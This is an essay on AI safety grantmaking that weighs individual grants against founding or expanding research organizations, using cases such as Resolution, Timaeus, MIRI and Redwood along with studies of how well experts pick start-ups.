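An individual grant is usually enough when one person can make real progress within a year using a laptop, an API budget or a few GPUs. Much theoretical work fits this description, as do quick tests of whether an idea deserves more money. The case for a grant is stronger if the researcher has already done similar work and has people to discuss it with. If not, a funder can pay for a desk in a shared office or find a mentor, which costs much less than starting an organization.

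AI agents now let one person run far more experiments than was possible when the fund made most of these grants, but a lone researcher still has no colleague to catch mistakes in the results.

Grants to independent researchers work poorly for problems that need non-public access to models, several kinds of expertise, or tools that someone must maintain for years. A funder may not know at the start which problems these are, so it makes sense to reconsider after repeated renewals. Smith's two years of stipends came to $160,000, not far below Coefficient Giving's smallest pre-seed grant. After spending that much, a funder should know the researcher well enough to decide whether to pay for colleagues too.

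## Why start a new organization instead of expanding an existing one?

When a problem needs a team, the obvious choice is to fund an organization that already has one. An established nonprofit has managers, payroll, a reputation that attracts applicants, and senior researchers who can mentor new hires. A founder has to build all of that while trying to do research. Larger organizations also tend to have lower shared costs per researcher, as in the earlier illustrative budget.

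Even people who want more organizations usually accept that founders should consider existing ones first. Coefficient Giving strongly recommends that would-be founders first talk to anyone who might already be working on their problem, and suggests using pre-seed money to do so. A founder might therefore use a first grant to learn that the project belongs elsewhere. Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo, wrote in 2023 that it is normally smarter to join an existing organization and help it grow, but he didn't think AI safety was in a normal situation.

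### The argument from unused talent

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Hobbhahn argues that existing organizations turn away many applicants who could do useful research and grow too slowly to hire them later, so new organizations could employ them. Hobbhahn adds that even if more than half of the new organizations failed, the field would lose little, because many of their staff would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

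He guessed there were 2 to 20 suitable people for every job opening. The lower figure is roughly for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one also includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He based this on Apollo's first hiring round and on seeing other groups reject people he thought someone should hire, and he admitted that he had no solid method.

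Hobbhahn also thought the field should grow tenfold every two years, which is more than 200% a year. He believed a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth in four years, or about 78% a year. Actual growth has been far slower than either. The number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, or about 26% a year, and at that rate tenfold growth takes about ten years. Kidd, who helps run MATS, gives a similar figure in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), with the number of working researchers growing by 25% a year while applications to the MATS fellowship grew by 80% a year.

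These figures support the claim that the field absorbs people slowly, but they don't show that founding more organizations would fix this. New groups were opening throughout those years, and the totals include their staff. Hobbhahn's target is also doubtful, because he reached it by comparing alignment with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo program, which employed about 400,000. Most of those people built things, whereas alignment may depend more on a few good ideas. AI agents also now do experimental work for which an organization would once have hired people.

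### Do organizations still turn away able people?

Existing programs turn away many applicants. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application). It is harder to tell how many of the rejected applicants could have done good research. In a reply to Kidd, one experienced grantmaker argued that a growing field attracts people who are good at looking suitable, and that the typical MATS fellow had become weaker over several cohorts. Kidd disagreed, pointing to better mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores.

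The grantmaker wanted fellows to understand why AI might be dangerous, while a growing number of MATS mentors mainly wanted people who could run experiments. A funder trying to fill a gap in alignment research may therefore find plenty of good experimenters but no one who can define a neglected problem.

More recent evidence points to a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that organizations lack senior researchers who can mentor junior ones. This shortage makes organizations extremely selective in hiring, and AI automation is raising the standard further. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material available in late April 2026, also finds that senior people are scarce and concludes that the field probably needs more leaders. It warns that many of the sources are outdated or unreliable, so nobody has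 a good estimate of how many able people are still looking for work.

Hobbhahn's first two steps therefore still look roughly right, but the third is weaker than it was. A new organization creates jobs, but its founders often come from the same small group of senior researchers. If someone who supervises four junior researchers leaves to start a group that employs four, and nobody takes over the old team, the field gains nothing. Hobbhahn answers that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that existing organizations give too few of them the chance. That may well be true over several years, but it won't help a funder who wants results next year.

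Lack of money is also a less convincing explanation than it was in 2023. Coefficient Giving expects to give $1 billion in 2026 and advises dozens of other AI safety funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Established nonprofits can ask for that money too, as Redwood and FAR.AI have done.

### What does a failed organization cost?

Hobbhahn proposed a starter package of $250,000 to $500,000 to support five people for six months. If they didn't work well together or found nothing worth pursuing, they could disband. He is probably right that the main cost would be money if the five are junior researchers with no other way into the field, since they would gain experience and could apply elsewhere.

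Critics of Hobbhahn's argument suggested that most people who can run an organization could also be managers in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. Suppose such a person could either lead four new researchers at an established nonprofit or found an organization that will employ ten if it succeeds and produce nothing if it fails. Founding is better on average only if the chance of success is above 40%. If the nonprofit would let the person hire only one researcher, the threshold falls to 10%.

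Hobbhahn replied that existing groups hired so slowly that a manager there was unlikely to build a team as fast as a founder could. But a funder can change that by offering the nonprofit a grant to hire the other three researchers, if the nonprofit wants to grow.

### Why organizations don't simply grow

Magdalena Wache used to think that expanding existing groups was better, but began to doubt this after talking to people at a few of them. In a reply to Hobbhahn, Wache wrote that growing is much harder than it looks. Larger organizations are harder to manage, and they don't necessarily save much on operations. Coordinating many people takes more effort, so a big group is slower to change direction. Its projects also share a reputation, so one badly flawed study can make people trust the others less.

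A group of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 40 has 780. Managers reduce the number of pairs who need to talk by dividing the staff into teams, but then someone has to coordinate the teams. In a research organization, that person is often one of the best researchers, who then has less time for research.

Redwood Research seems to have run into some of these difficulties. It planned to grow fairly quickly, but by 2023 it had decided to shrink again. The limits need not be permanent, since Redwood's large 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving is meant to pay for growth. Kidd argues that funders also caused some of the slow growth, because they sometimes deliberately held back young organizations when they thought rapid growth was risky.

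Wache's evidence comes from only a few conversations, and most of these drawbacks will also affect a new organization once it grows. They are better reasons for having several small organizations than for always preferring new ones. Large organizations also add more people than small ones if both grow at the same percentage rate, which is a common assumption. A nonprofit with 100 people that grows by 20% in a year adds 20 people, and few new groups hire that many in their first year.

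### When nobody inside wants the project

An organization can be hiring and still neglect a problem because its managers think other work is better. They may be right, but if a funder disagrees, a larger grant will mostly pay for more of what the organization already does. One reader of Hobbhahn's post was surprised at how few organizations hire people with unusual research ideas, and could name only FAR.AI, which seemed small to them.

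A gap in research is a stronger reason to start an organization than unused talent, and the two can lead to different kinds of organizations. Hobbhahn told prospective founders that they didn't need a great idea of their own and could spend a year repeating or extending other people's research before developing their own ideas. An organization that starts this way creates jobs for researchers but leaves the gap unfilled.

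Other critics worried that the usual advice to founders, such as joining an incubator or asking many people for feedback, steers them toward already popular problems. Kidd replied that popular areas also have room for new organizations. He counted only three or four decent-sized organizations that test AI models for dangerous behavior, and thought more would be useful. He may be right about testing, but a funder with a particular gap in mind should ask what research question a new organization would pursue before funding it.

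### Resolution's case for a large new organization

Resolution is the most expensive attempt so far to fill several gaps with one new organization. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus launched it in June 2026 as Sequent. They included Geoffrey Irving, who had been UK AISI's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured position in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the name had changed because a startup was already called Sequent.

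The founders wanted $100 million to $150 million at first and 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's largest grant for technical AI safety so far. The conditional $52 million partly protects Coefficient Giving if growth is as hard as Wache suggests.

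Resolution's founders argue in their launch announcement that different areas of alignment theory depend on each other. Timaeus's mathematics might show when to intervene in a model's training, but not what behavior to aim for. Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people, could supply that aim, but it would work better with a good theory of what models tend to learn. Colleagues in one building can talk every day, while separate organizations that share ideas every six months would have only six exchanges if superintelligence arrives in three years.

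The founders also expect that one large organization can spread the cost of meeting AI companies' security demands over many projects and raise money more easily than a collection of small groups. It needs a lot of money because they expect most of their impact to come from automating research.

These are all reasons to be large, and they would apply equally to an established theory group that expanded. The founders started a new organization because there was no large theory organization to join and they expected their reputations to attract theorists. Their expectation is plausible, but well-known researchers can also attract colleagues to an existing organization.

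The founders want to avoid the pull toward urgent work inside AI companies, and to be free to raise the alarm if they find that alignment is too hard. Clark also values this independence in *Import AI 461*, despite having co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the founders might criticize. But an established nonprofit would have been just as independent of the companies.

Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that safety researchers at AI companies face diminishing returns, and that many should move to governments or nonprofits. His own move, though, took a chief scientist out of government. Whatever UK AISI lost when he and his colleagues left is a downside of founding Resolution that the grant amount doesn't reflect.

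Irving's team had already tried paying other people to fill gaps. UK AISI's Alignment Project made 60 awards, which together came to less than a quarter of what Resolution received. The team left to start Resolution about four months after the government announced the awards. That was far too early to judge most of the research, so the team's departure doesn't show that the grants had failed.

### What the merger with Timaeus shows

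Timaeus was already a nonprofit with staff and a research program, so Coefficient Giving could have given it more money without otherwise changing it. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy in January 2025. The Resolution grant is about 100 times larger. The new leaders and wider research program presumably explain some of the difference, but the funder also had much more to spend by 2026. It isn't clear how much Timaeus alone could have raised with an ambitious expansion plan.

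Resolution may legally be the same organization as Timaeus. Simplify's job-board profile, *Resolution*, describes a name change from Timaeus in October 2026 and refers to the organization as Timaeus Research Inc. The profile is weak evidence, because it gives the launch date as May instead of June. If it is correct about the name change, the founders kept an existing legal entity, while most new organizations have to create one.

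A funder can change an organization's leaders, research program, size and legal entity separately. Resolution kept the Timaeus researchers and their program but changed the leadership and the size, so it didn't have to assemble a whole team of strangers. The disadvantage is that two groups that used to set their own priorities now answer to the same chief scientist. To preserve some variety, Resolution gives a handful of research directors wide control over direction, culture and hiring in their own areas.

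The merger does little to help the people Hobbhahn's argument is about. Resolution would need to hire 20 to 40 people a year to meet its target, while a field of 600 that grows by 25% adds 150. Many of Resolution's hires will come from other alignment groups, and its founders said at launch that they didn't plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring. They acknowledged that this might reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and that they might make it harder for others to find experienced founders.

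Smaller organizations will also find it hard to match Resolution's pay. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, offers $236,000 to $930,000 depending on seniority. The top salary would pay for more than four of the nonprofit researchers in the earlier example. Resolution has a small budget for grants to other groups and has promised to speak up for them with funders, but a group that loses its only senior researcher may need more help than that.

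### New teams inside existing organizations

A reader of Hobbhahn's post argued that new teams should sit under established organizations, because every independent group is another place where dangerous information might leak or where someone might accidentally make AI more capable. The reader wanted these teams to obey those organizations' leaders fully and have limited access to sensitive information.

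If each organization has a 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year, ten independent organizations have a 40% chance of at least one leak among them. But the risk may depend more on how many people have access than on how many organizations employ them. In that case, merging the organizations wouldn't make a leak less likely, and a leak could expose more. Giving a host organization full control over a neglected project would also be a poor arrangement, because its managers could redirect the team to work they prefer.

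Resolution has since tried a looser arrangement. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announces that five researchers will continue a line of theory associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits. They want to understand minds well enough to predict how a superintelligent system would behave. One of their projects relates to the research on trust that individual grants supported in 2025 and 2026. The team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later, which could soften Resolution's effect on younger people.

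Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI could speed up its research and partly to be around other theorists, but it did not adopt all of Resolution's views. Gillen worried that Resolution's work on automation might also make AI more capable, and he considers delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence more important than most technical research. The team doesn't want joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution, and Resolution plans to publish some of the future disagreements between them.

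So an organization can take in a team that doubts part of its program. But Resolution was unusually well placed to do this, because it had plenty of money and its founders had listed this kind of theory among their interests from the beginning. A typical nonprofit is much less likely to make room for an idea its managers dislike.

A new group can also start separately and join a larger one later. In 2023, Hobbhahn judged the work of two fairly junior researchers, Jesse Hoogland and Kaarel Hänni, promising enough that he would have paid more than $500,000 for another year of it. Hoogland co-founded Timaeus, while Hänni led research at Cadenza Labs, a small group that was seeking funding at the time. Both now work at Resolution. Because Timaeus was independent, its founders had time to develop an approach before having to fit it into anyone else's plans, and by 2026 a much larger organization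 wanted it.

A funder who prefers to start inside an existing organization can try to use the grant to give the team some of that freedom. The agreement could give the team its own budget, let its leader choose whom to hire, and let the team take unspent money to another charity if the host shuts it down. A host that refuses these terms may still be a good place for the researchers, but the funder has less reason to expect work on the neglected problem to continue there.

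## Can funders tell which founders will succeed?

Studies of start-ups suggest that experts can usually screen out weak applicants but have much more trouble picking the best of the rest. Picking founders is probably even harder for alignment funders, because people may still disagree years later about which organizations succeeded.

### What a funder has to judge

Founders of a research organization need research taste, the ability to choose problems worth solving and notice when an approach isn't working. Past papers are some evidence of it, although a supervisor or coauthor may have chosen the problem. Founders also have to hire, manage and sometimes dismiss people, which many good researchers have never done. A funder has to judge founders' integrity, since most of what it learns about the work will come from them. It is also hard for a funder to tell whether founders will persist through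 setbacks before they have faced any.

A software company soon learns whether anyone will pay for its product. Samantha Kagel, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, argues in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) that nonprofits lack this pressure, which generally makes founding them less efficient. A health charity can count the babies it treats and estimate how many it saved. A group working on a theory of how neural networks learn has no such number, so it can publish, hire and raise money for years without anyone knowing whether the theory will help make AI safe.

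Weak feedback also makes it hard for funders to get better at picking founders. An investor who backs 100 start-ups can eventually compare each prediction with a financial result, but an alignment funder may have backed only ten organizations, with no agreed way to measure their success.

### How well do experts pick start-ups?

Investors do better than chance at picking companies that succeed. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied a Chicago investor that considered more than 8,000 young companies between 2015 and 2021, scored 366 of them in detail and funded 114. About 10% of all the companies it considered went on to raise at least $10 million in venture capital. The figure was 15% for those it scored but turned down and 32% for those it funded, but about two-thirds of its choices still didn't raise that much. The investor made small investments and gave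 little help with running the companies, so most of the difference between the groups probably reflects good selection.

Ranking the companies that pass the first screening is harder. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained the scores that partners at a large, successful venture capital firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and eventual returns was only 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in returns. The study covers only companies the firm funded, so it can't show how well the partners rejected bad ones.

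McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, studied a Nigerian business plan competition that attracted almost 24,000 applicants. They found that expert judges' scores did not predict which firms would survive, or their employment, sales or profits three years later. The judges read long anonymous plans from applicants who had already passed a first round, but never met the applicants. Statistical models that used up to 566 facts about each applicant were not much more accurate. Even the best models typically identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth.

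The prize money mattered far more than the scores. Winners received almost $50,000 on average, and 94% of them were running a business three years later, compared with 58% of the others. The organizers chose most of the winners by lottery from a group of semi-finalists, and an earlier analysis of that lottery confirmed that the money itself helped firms start and survive. An alignment funder should be wary of treating its grantees' survival as proof of its good judgment, because a nonprofit with two years of funding will usually last two years.

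Investors may also put too much weight on the founders. The Chicago investor's scores for teams, which covered experience, skills and passion, helped predict which companies would raise their first $1 million. They did not predict which would raise more than $10 million or survive. Scores for the product and the market were better predictors of both. Jang and Kaplan suggest a good team explains early progress, while the business matters more later.

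In alignment research, the closest equivalent to the product and market is the research problem and the plan for solving it. A funder has good reason to examine these as closely as the founders' résumés. But researchers often change their plans, and the ability to find a better one is part of what makes a good founder.

Some evidence suggests that experts can judge technical ideas. A mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent its volunteer mentors short summaries of new ventures that contained little about the founders. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) compared the mentors' interest with what later happened to 652 ventures. About 22% of the ventures reached the market. A one-standard-deviation increase in interest was associated with an increase of almost four percentage points in a venture's chance of reaching the market.

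This worked only in research-heavy fields such as medical devices and energy, and mainly for ventures based on academic research or with patent filings. The mentors' interest did little to predict how software ventures would do. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), reports the same difference. An alignment organization that builds on published results may resemble a medical device start-up more than a consumer app, which is mildly encouraging. However, the MIT result relied on the combined opinions of a large and varied group, with more than 100 mentors active on average, and few alignment proposals get nearly that many independent readers.

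AI models can also make these predictions. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on the anonymized education and job histories of 9,000 founders. The models had to identify founders whose companies later raised, sold for or went public at more than $500 million. About 29% of GPT-4o's picks were correct, in a dataset where 9% of founders had succeeded. Success is rarer in the real market, at 1.9% for founders overall, 3.2% for those backed by the start-up program Y Combinator and 5.6% for those backed by top venture firms.

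That is 3.2 times the dataset's success rate, slightly better than the top firms, which achieved 2.9 times the market's rate. The comparison is rough because the investors chose from a different pool and could help their companies after investing. Newer models would probably do better. But nobody has a list of thousands of past alignment founders with agreed outcomes on which to test a model.

### The record of charity incubators

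Ambitious Impact chooses the idea before the founders. Its staff look for cost-effective ways to help people or animals, then recruit founders and match them with ideas and with each other during an eight-week program. It has helped launch more than 50 nonprofits since 2018, and roughly 85% of participants secure funding for their first year. About a quarter of the organizations close within two years. Kagel thinks the closure rate could be higher, because a portfolio built for a few large successes should include many failures.

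Kagel cares more about personality than credentials, and looks for persistence, a strong focus on impact and the ability to work with others. Co-founders who work badly together are a common cause of failure. The program now tries to make participants disagree early so its staff can see how they handle it. A funder of research organizations could similarly pay prospective co-founders to work on a small project together.

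The incubator has also tried to measure success more directly. In *After launch how are CE charities progressing*, which covers 23 charities, it estimated in 2023 that 40% were at least as cost-effective as the best in their fields, 40% were having some impact but were less impressive or too new to judge, and 20% had closed or might close.

Some readers found these results implausibly good. One said that about 5% would be more believable and asked whether the measurement was circular, since the incubator had chosen each idea because its own research predicted a large impact. Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the incubator, agreed that circularity was a real concern and said outside evaluators such as GiveWell were the best check. He also argued that a charity needs less to count as a success, because few others compete to be the most cost-effective and it doesn't have to become enormous.

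These rates are weak evidence about alignment organizations, because Ambitious Impact starts with ideas that already have evidence behind them, while a funder trying to fill a gap in alignment research often doesn't know if any approach will work. Ambitious Impact's distinction between a bad idea and bad execution is more useful. If a capable team tests an idea properly and finds that it doesn't work, the founders may deserve another grant. If the team fell apart, the idea hasn't had a fair test.

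### Incubators for AI safety founders

Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* describes an attempt to identify promising founders for AI safety organizations. Catalyze wanted researchers with a good track record, a promising proposal and an aptitude for managing others. It planned to match them with generalists who had about two years of project management experience. A panel of experts with diverse opinions was to assess the proposals.

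Unusually, Catalyze set targets in advance. It aimed for at least 30% of the new organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, and for the organizations together to present at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years. It also aimed for 60% of participants to still be working with a co-founder from the program four months after it ended.

The pilot ran in London in the winter of 2024–25, with 11 participating organizations. Catalyze later highlighted three of them. Luthien, which is turning research on AI control into a usable product, had raised nearly $190,000. Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, had raised $110,000. Wiser Human, which models threats from AI agents, had raised $15,000. Participants estimated that the program had saved them about 11 months on average.

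Catalyze reported these results within months of the program, too early to tell whether it had met its main targets. The money came from Catalyze's own network of donors, so it is better evidence that people close to the program liked the founders than that the founders were doing good research. The network typically gives new nonprofits about $50,000 to $300,000, according to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, so a group would usually need other backers to reach $1 million. The 11-month figure is the participants' own guess, and there was no comparison group of founders who started without help.

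The organizer of the co-founding program that filled 30 places in five days, keesbrinkmans, thought that emailing selected people had found more capable participants than posting on social media. If so, deciding whom to invite is an important part of choosing founders, and funders who only compare applications skip it.

### Does the field undervalue founders?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that AI safety has too few founders partly because researchers and prolific writers have higher status, which drives would-be founders away. He also thinks the people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and skeptical, while starting an organization suits people who are comfortable with risk. Kidd acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest as a founder and that many of his claims lack good evidence.

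Oliver Habryka, the former Long-Term Future Fund manager, supports starting more organizations but disagreed with Kidd's reasons. He replied that the field doesn't lack growth, and that anyone who only wants growth can join an existing large organization. He thinks founders' understanding of the problem matters more in AI safety than in business because no market will correct them. He wants founders to show that understanding by publishing their ideas, or to spend a substantial period learning from someone who has.

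Kidd answered that founders should test their ideas thoroughly but don't all need to write research or forum posts. He made an exception for research organizations, whose founders he thinks should often lead papers. So the two disagree less about the organizations that would fill gaps in alignment research than about training programs and other support for the field. Both would want evidence that at least one founder of a research group can do good research.

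Another reader objected to Kidd's enthusiasm for risk. Investors can take a chance on bold founders because they can't lose more than they put in, but an AI safety organization can do far more harm than wasting its grant, for example by speeding up dangerous AI. The reader also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. If many people independently consider a harmful project, it goes ahead when just one of them wrongly thinks it is good.

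Kidd replied that serious harm is rare. He argued that so many people are already working to make AI more capable that a small organization adds very little, although a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group could be an exception. Habryka had expected many young founders to end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety.

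If all 150 do some good, the two would cancel out the benefits only if each did 75 times as much harm as a typical one does good. That seems unlikely for a seller of training data, but much more likely for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose founders Habryka considers central examples of founders in AI safety. Kidd's count leaves those companies out, and people who disagree about whether they made the world safer will also disagree about how risky founders are. Habryka also expects more start-ups like Mechanize, because selling training environments has only recently become very profitable.

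Kidd's answer is fairly convincing for a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. A funder should be more careful with a group whose research could also make AI more capable, or whose founders might turn it into a company. Before paying such a group, the funder could set conditions on publication and on changes to the group's purpose.

### Paying for a trial first

If experts can't reliably choose founders in advance, a funder can pay several teams to start and then give more money to the ones that do well. Kerr and colleagues give an example of why this helps. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $890 on average after its costs. A 10% chance of $890 is worth $89, so the test is worth buying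 at any price below that, even though most such tests will give a bad result.

The same reasoning applies to alignment teams. Suppose one team in five is good, and early results are promising for 70% of good teams and 20% of the others. A funder gives ten teams $1 million each for a trial. On average, two of the teams are good, and 1.4 of those have promising results, as do 1.6 of the eight weaker teams. The funder then gives $10 million to each of the three promising teams. It could have spent the same $40 million by giving four teams $10 million each at the start.

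| How the funder spends $40 million | Good teams that get $10 million |
|---|---|
| Ten trials, then three large grants | 1.4 |
| Four large grants at once | 0.8 |
| Ten trials with uninformative results, then three large grants | 0.6 |

Without trials, the funder would need to raise its success rate from 20% to 35% to match the first row. Few of the studies above suggest that anyone could do that from interviews and proposals alone. But trials are worth their cost only if the early results help predict whether a team is good. If fewer than 27% of the teams that receive large grants are good, the funder would do better to skip the trials.

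Early results from alignment research can easily mislead funders. A new group's first paper may come from work its founders began before the grant, as with Apollo and Timaeus. Groups working on a popular topic may also publish faster than those working on a neglected one. A funder could instead look at whom the founders managed to hire, how they responded when an experiment failed and whether independent researchers found their results useful. It should choose these tests before the trial, when it has less reason to make excuses for a team it likes.

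The case for staging also depends on having ten teams that want to work on the problem. If there are only two, giving each $10 million upfront costs $20 million and backs 0.4 good teams on average. Trials would cut the average cost to $8 million but back only 0.28 good teams, because some good teams have a bad first year. A funder with plenty of money and few applicants might reasonably skip the trial. Trials could also deter some of the best founders, because senior people may refuse to leave a secure job for one year of funding.

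### Is it safer to pick a professor or an independent researcher?

A professor usually has years of papers, former students and colleagues for a funder to consult, and has already managed a lab. An independent researcher may have a shorter record, but a small grant can extend it, as the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to Turner did. Neither has to build an organization before starting research, so the funder has less to judge.

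The bigger danger with a professor is that a capable lab will spend the money on something else. Suppose a funder is 80% sure that a professor can do the research but only 50% sure that the lab will work on the gap. The chance of useful work is then 40%. If the funder is only 40% sure that a founder can do the research and run the organization, but 90% sure that the founder will stick to the problem, the chance is 36%. These figures are invented, but they show that a founder's stronger commitment can nearly make up for a professor's better record.

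Independent researchers can also drift to other subjects, especially when their next grant depends on what another funder likes. But the funder loses much less when it chooses badly. The $1 million for one team's trial could support more than nine independent researchers for a year, at $107,000 each. If one of them showed good research taste and wanted to lead others, the funder would already know something about a possible founder.

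## What happens to an organization when its research direction fails?

If an independent researcher's idea fails, the grant runs out and the researcher moves on. An organization whose research direction fails may still have staff, an office, loyal donors and money in the bank. Its leaders can close it, change its program, spin out the part that works or merge with another group, as Timaeus did when it joined Resolution, though for other reasons. They can also carry on much as before, and a funder may not notice for years.

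### Why an organization can outlive its purpose

The people best placed to see that a direction has failed usually earn their living from it. A director who admits it may have to lay off friends, some of whom left secure jobs to join. Many of the staff came because they believed in the approach, so dropping it can feel like losing their reason to work together. Donors who have supported a group for years often trust its leaders more than any one project, and may keep giving after the project stops working.

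Without agreed measures of success, outsiders may not notice when a group keeps publishing in a direction its best researchers privately doubt. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a member's history of the Oxford research institute, Sandberg (2024) warns that organizations can lose their mission and keep using resources that would do more good elsewhere.

Savings make it easier for an organization to continue after its research direction fails. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2024. MIRI (2024) expected to finish that year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Reserves like these protect an organization from a bad year or a funder's mistake, but they also let it go a long time without having to persuade anyone new that its work is worthwhile.

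These pressures are hard to measure, since an organization that has outlived its purpose rarely announces it.

### What is a good team worth?

Closing an organization also breaks up its team, and a team that works well together is hard to replace. The five-person nonprofit in the earlier example costs $1.1 million a year, so giving it six months to look for a new direction would cost $550,000. In the staged funding example, one new team in five was good and each trial cost $1 million, so a funder would spend $5 million on trials for every good team it backed. If the funder knows the old team is good, the six months are worth funding if the team has at least an 11% chance of finding a direction worth pursuing. If the funder is only half sure the team is good, the threshold is 22%. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, because trials of new teams also produce some research.

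Ambitious Impact's distinction between a bad idea and bad execution is useful, but the people involved in a failed project can't always tell which was to blame. The team may also be good only at the kind of work that has just failed. For example, mathematicians who spent three years on one theory won't necessarily be good at running experiments on large models.

### How MIRI gave up its main research program

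MIRI has changed its program more often than most organizations. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive (Malo, 2024), traces the changes to 2000, when the founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities concerned with existential risk and careful reasoning. In 2013 it turned to theoretical research on goal-directed systems, and in 2017 to a new program with much more engineering.

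The 2017 program looked for new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to align and would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train nearly all modern AI. In December 2019, MIRI's leaders felt they were making steady progress, though the concrete results had disappointed them. A year later Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed." He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because they expected advanced AI to arrive before research at that pace could help. Soares didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

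Soares described this as a judgment by MIRI's research leaders, not a decision by a funder. Some staff left because the new plans didn't suit their skills. Others tried to rescue the old program or began different experiments. In 2020, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. Most of this money probably arrived before the announcement, so it isn't evidence that donors knowingly funded a failed program. But it let MIRI look for a new direction without first raising more money.

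MIRI's leaders spent about two years looking for better plans. During that time, they also supported its older research on a smaller scale and wrote about why they thought the situation was so dangerous. MIRI spent at least $5.4 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so it spent at least $10.8 million in 2021 and 2022 combined. Some of that paid for research that MIRI still considered useful, so only part of it was the cost of regrouping.

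In 2023, MIRI turned to policy and communication. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls these its new top priority and explains that its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. They were more hopeful because ChatGPT's release had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss extinction risk, and because a magazine article by Yudkowsky had received a better response than MIRI expected.

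One MIRI staff member disagreed in a dissent that Malo published with the announcement, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted more experimental researchers and more technical work on safety standards, and expected influencing AI companies to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years. A reader who welcomed the change asked whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do policy work. MIRI dealt with this partly by hiring new people for communications and governance research.

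A donor who had supported MIRI to fill a gap in alignment research was now supporting a largely different organization. MIRI acknowledged in 2024 that it didn't know how many of its 2019 funders would pay for the new strategy. That uncertainty is healthy because it means MIRI has to make its case to funders again. It would have been more useful in 2021, when MIRI had no new strategy but had enough money to continue without one.

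### What can outsiders learn from a failed program?

MIRI kept most of its 2017 research program private by default because its researchers feared that publishing would speed up dangerous AI. It warned that its public research was not representative of the whole. The secrecy made the program's failure hard for others to learn from. Another group with a similar idea can read that the program didn't work but can't check which parts failed or whether a different team might have succeeded.

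The secrecy also left donors with little to judge the team by. In the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), one reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets, and an explanation of which failures had been reasonable bets. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the organization mainly seeks donors who will fund a range of unusual projects without a full justification of each. The employee thought the failed research push had been absolutely the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. (The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but presumably meant the program that began in 2017.) The employee considered MIRI's earlier theoretical research and its recent book on AI risk clear successes.

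A good bet can produce nothing, and outsiders then can't tell it from a bad one. The employee believed that MIRI's private estimates of whether its projects would work had been fairly accurate. If MIRI had shown those estimates to a few trusted outsiders in advance, a donor would have some way to check this.

### Redwood's change of direction

Redwood Research is a more encouraging example. In 2021, it described itself as an applied alignment research lab with ten staff, and its three-person board included its chief executive. It later dropped or cut back some of its first projects and lost several people. The team then became known for its work on AI control, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million in funding for it.

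If a funder had insisted on closing Redwood when its first projects disappointed, the group that did this research would have broken up, though the same people might have done the work elsewhere. Redwood moved to another neglected alignment problem, while MIRI shifted its main effort out of alignment research altogether. A change like Redwood's loses little for a funder who cares about alignment research in general, but a funder who gave money to fill a particular gap loses the team working on it in either case.

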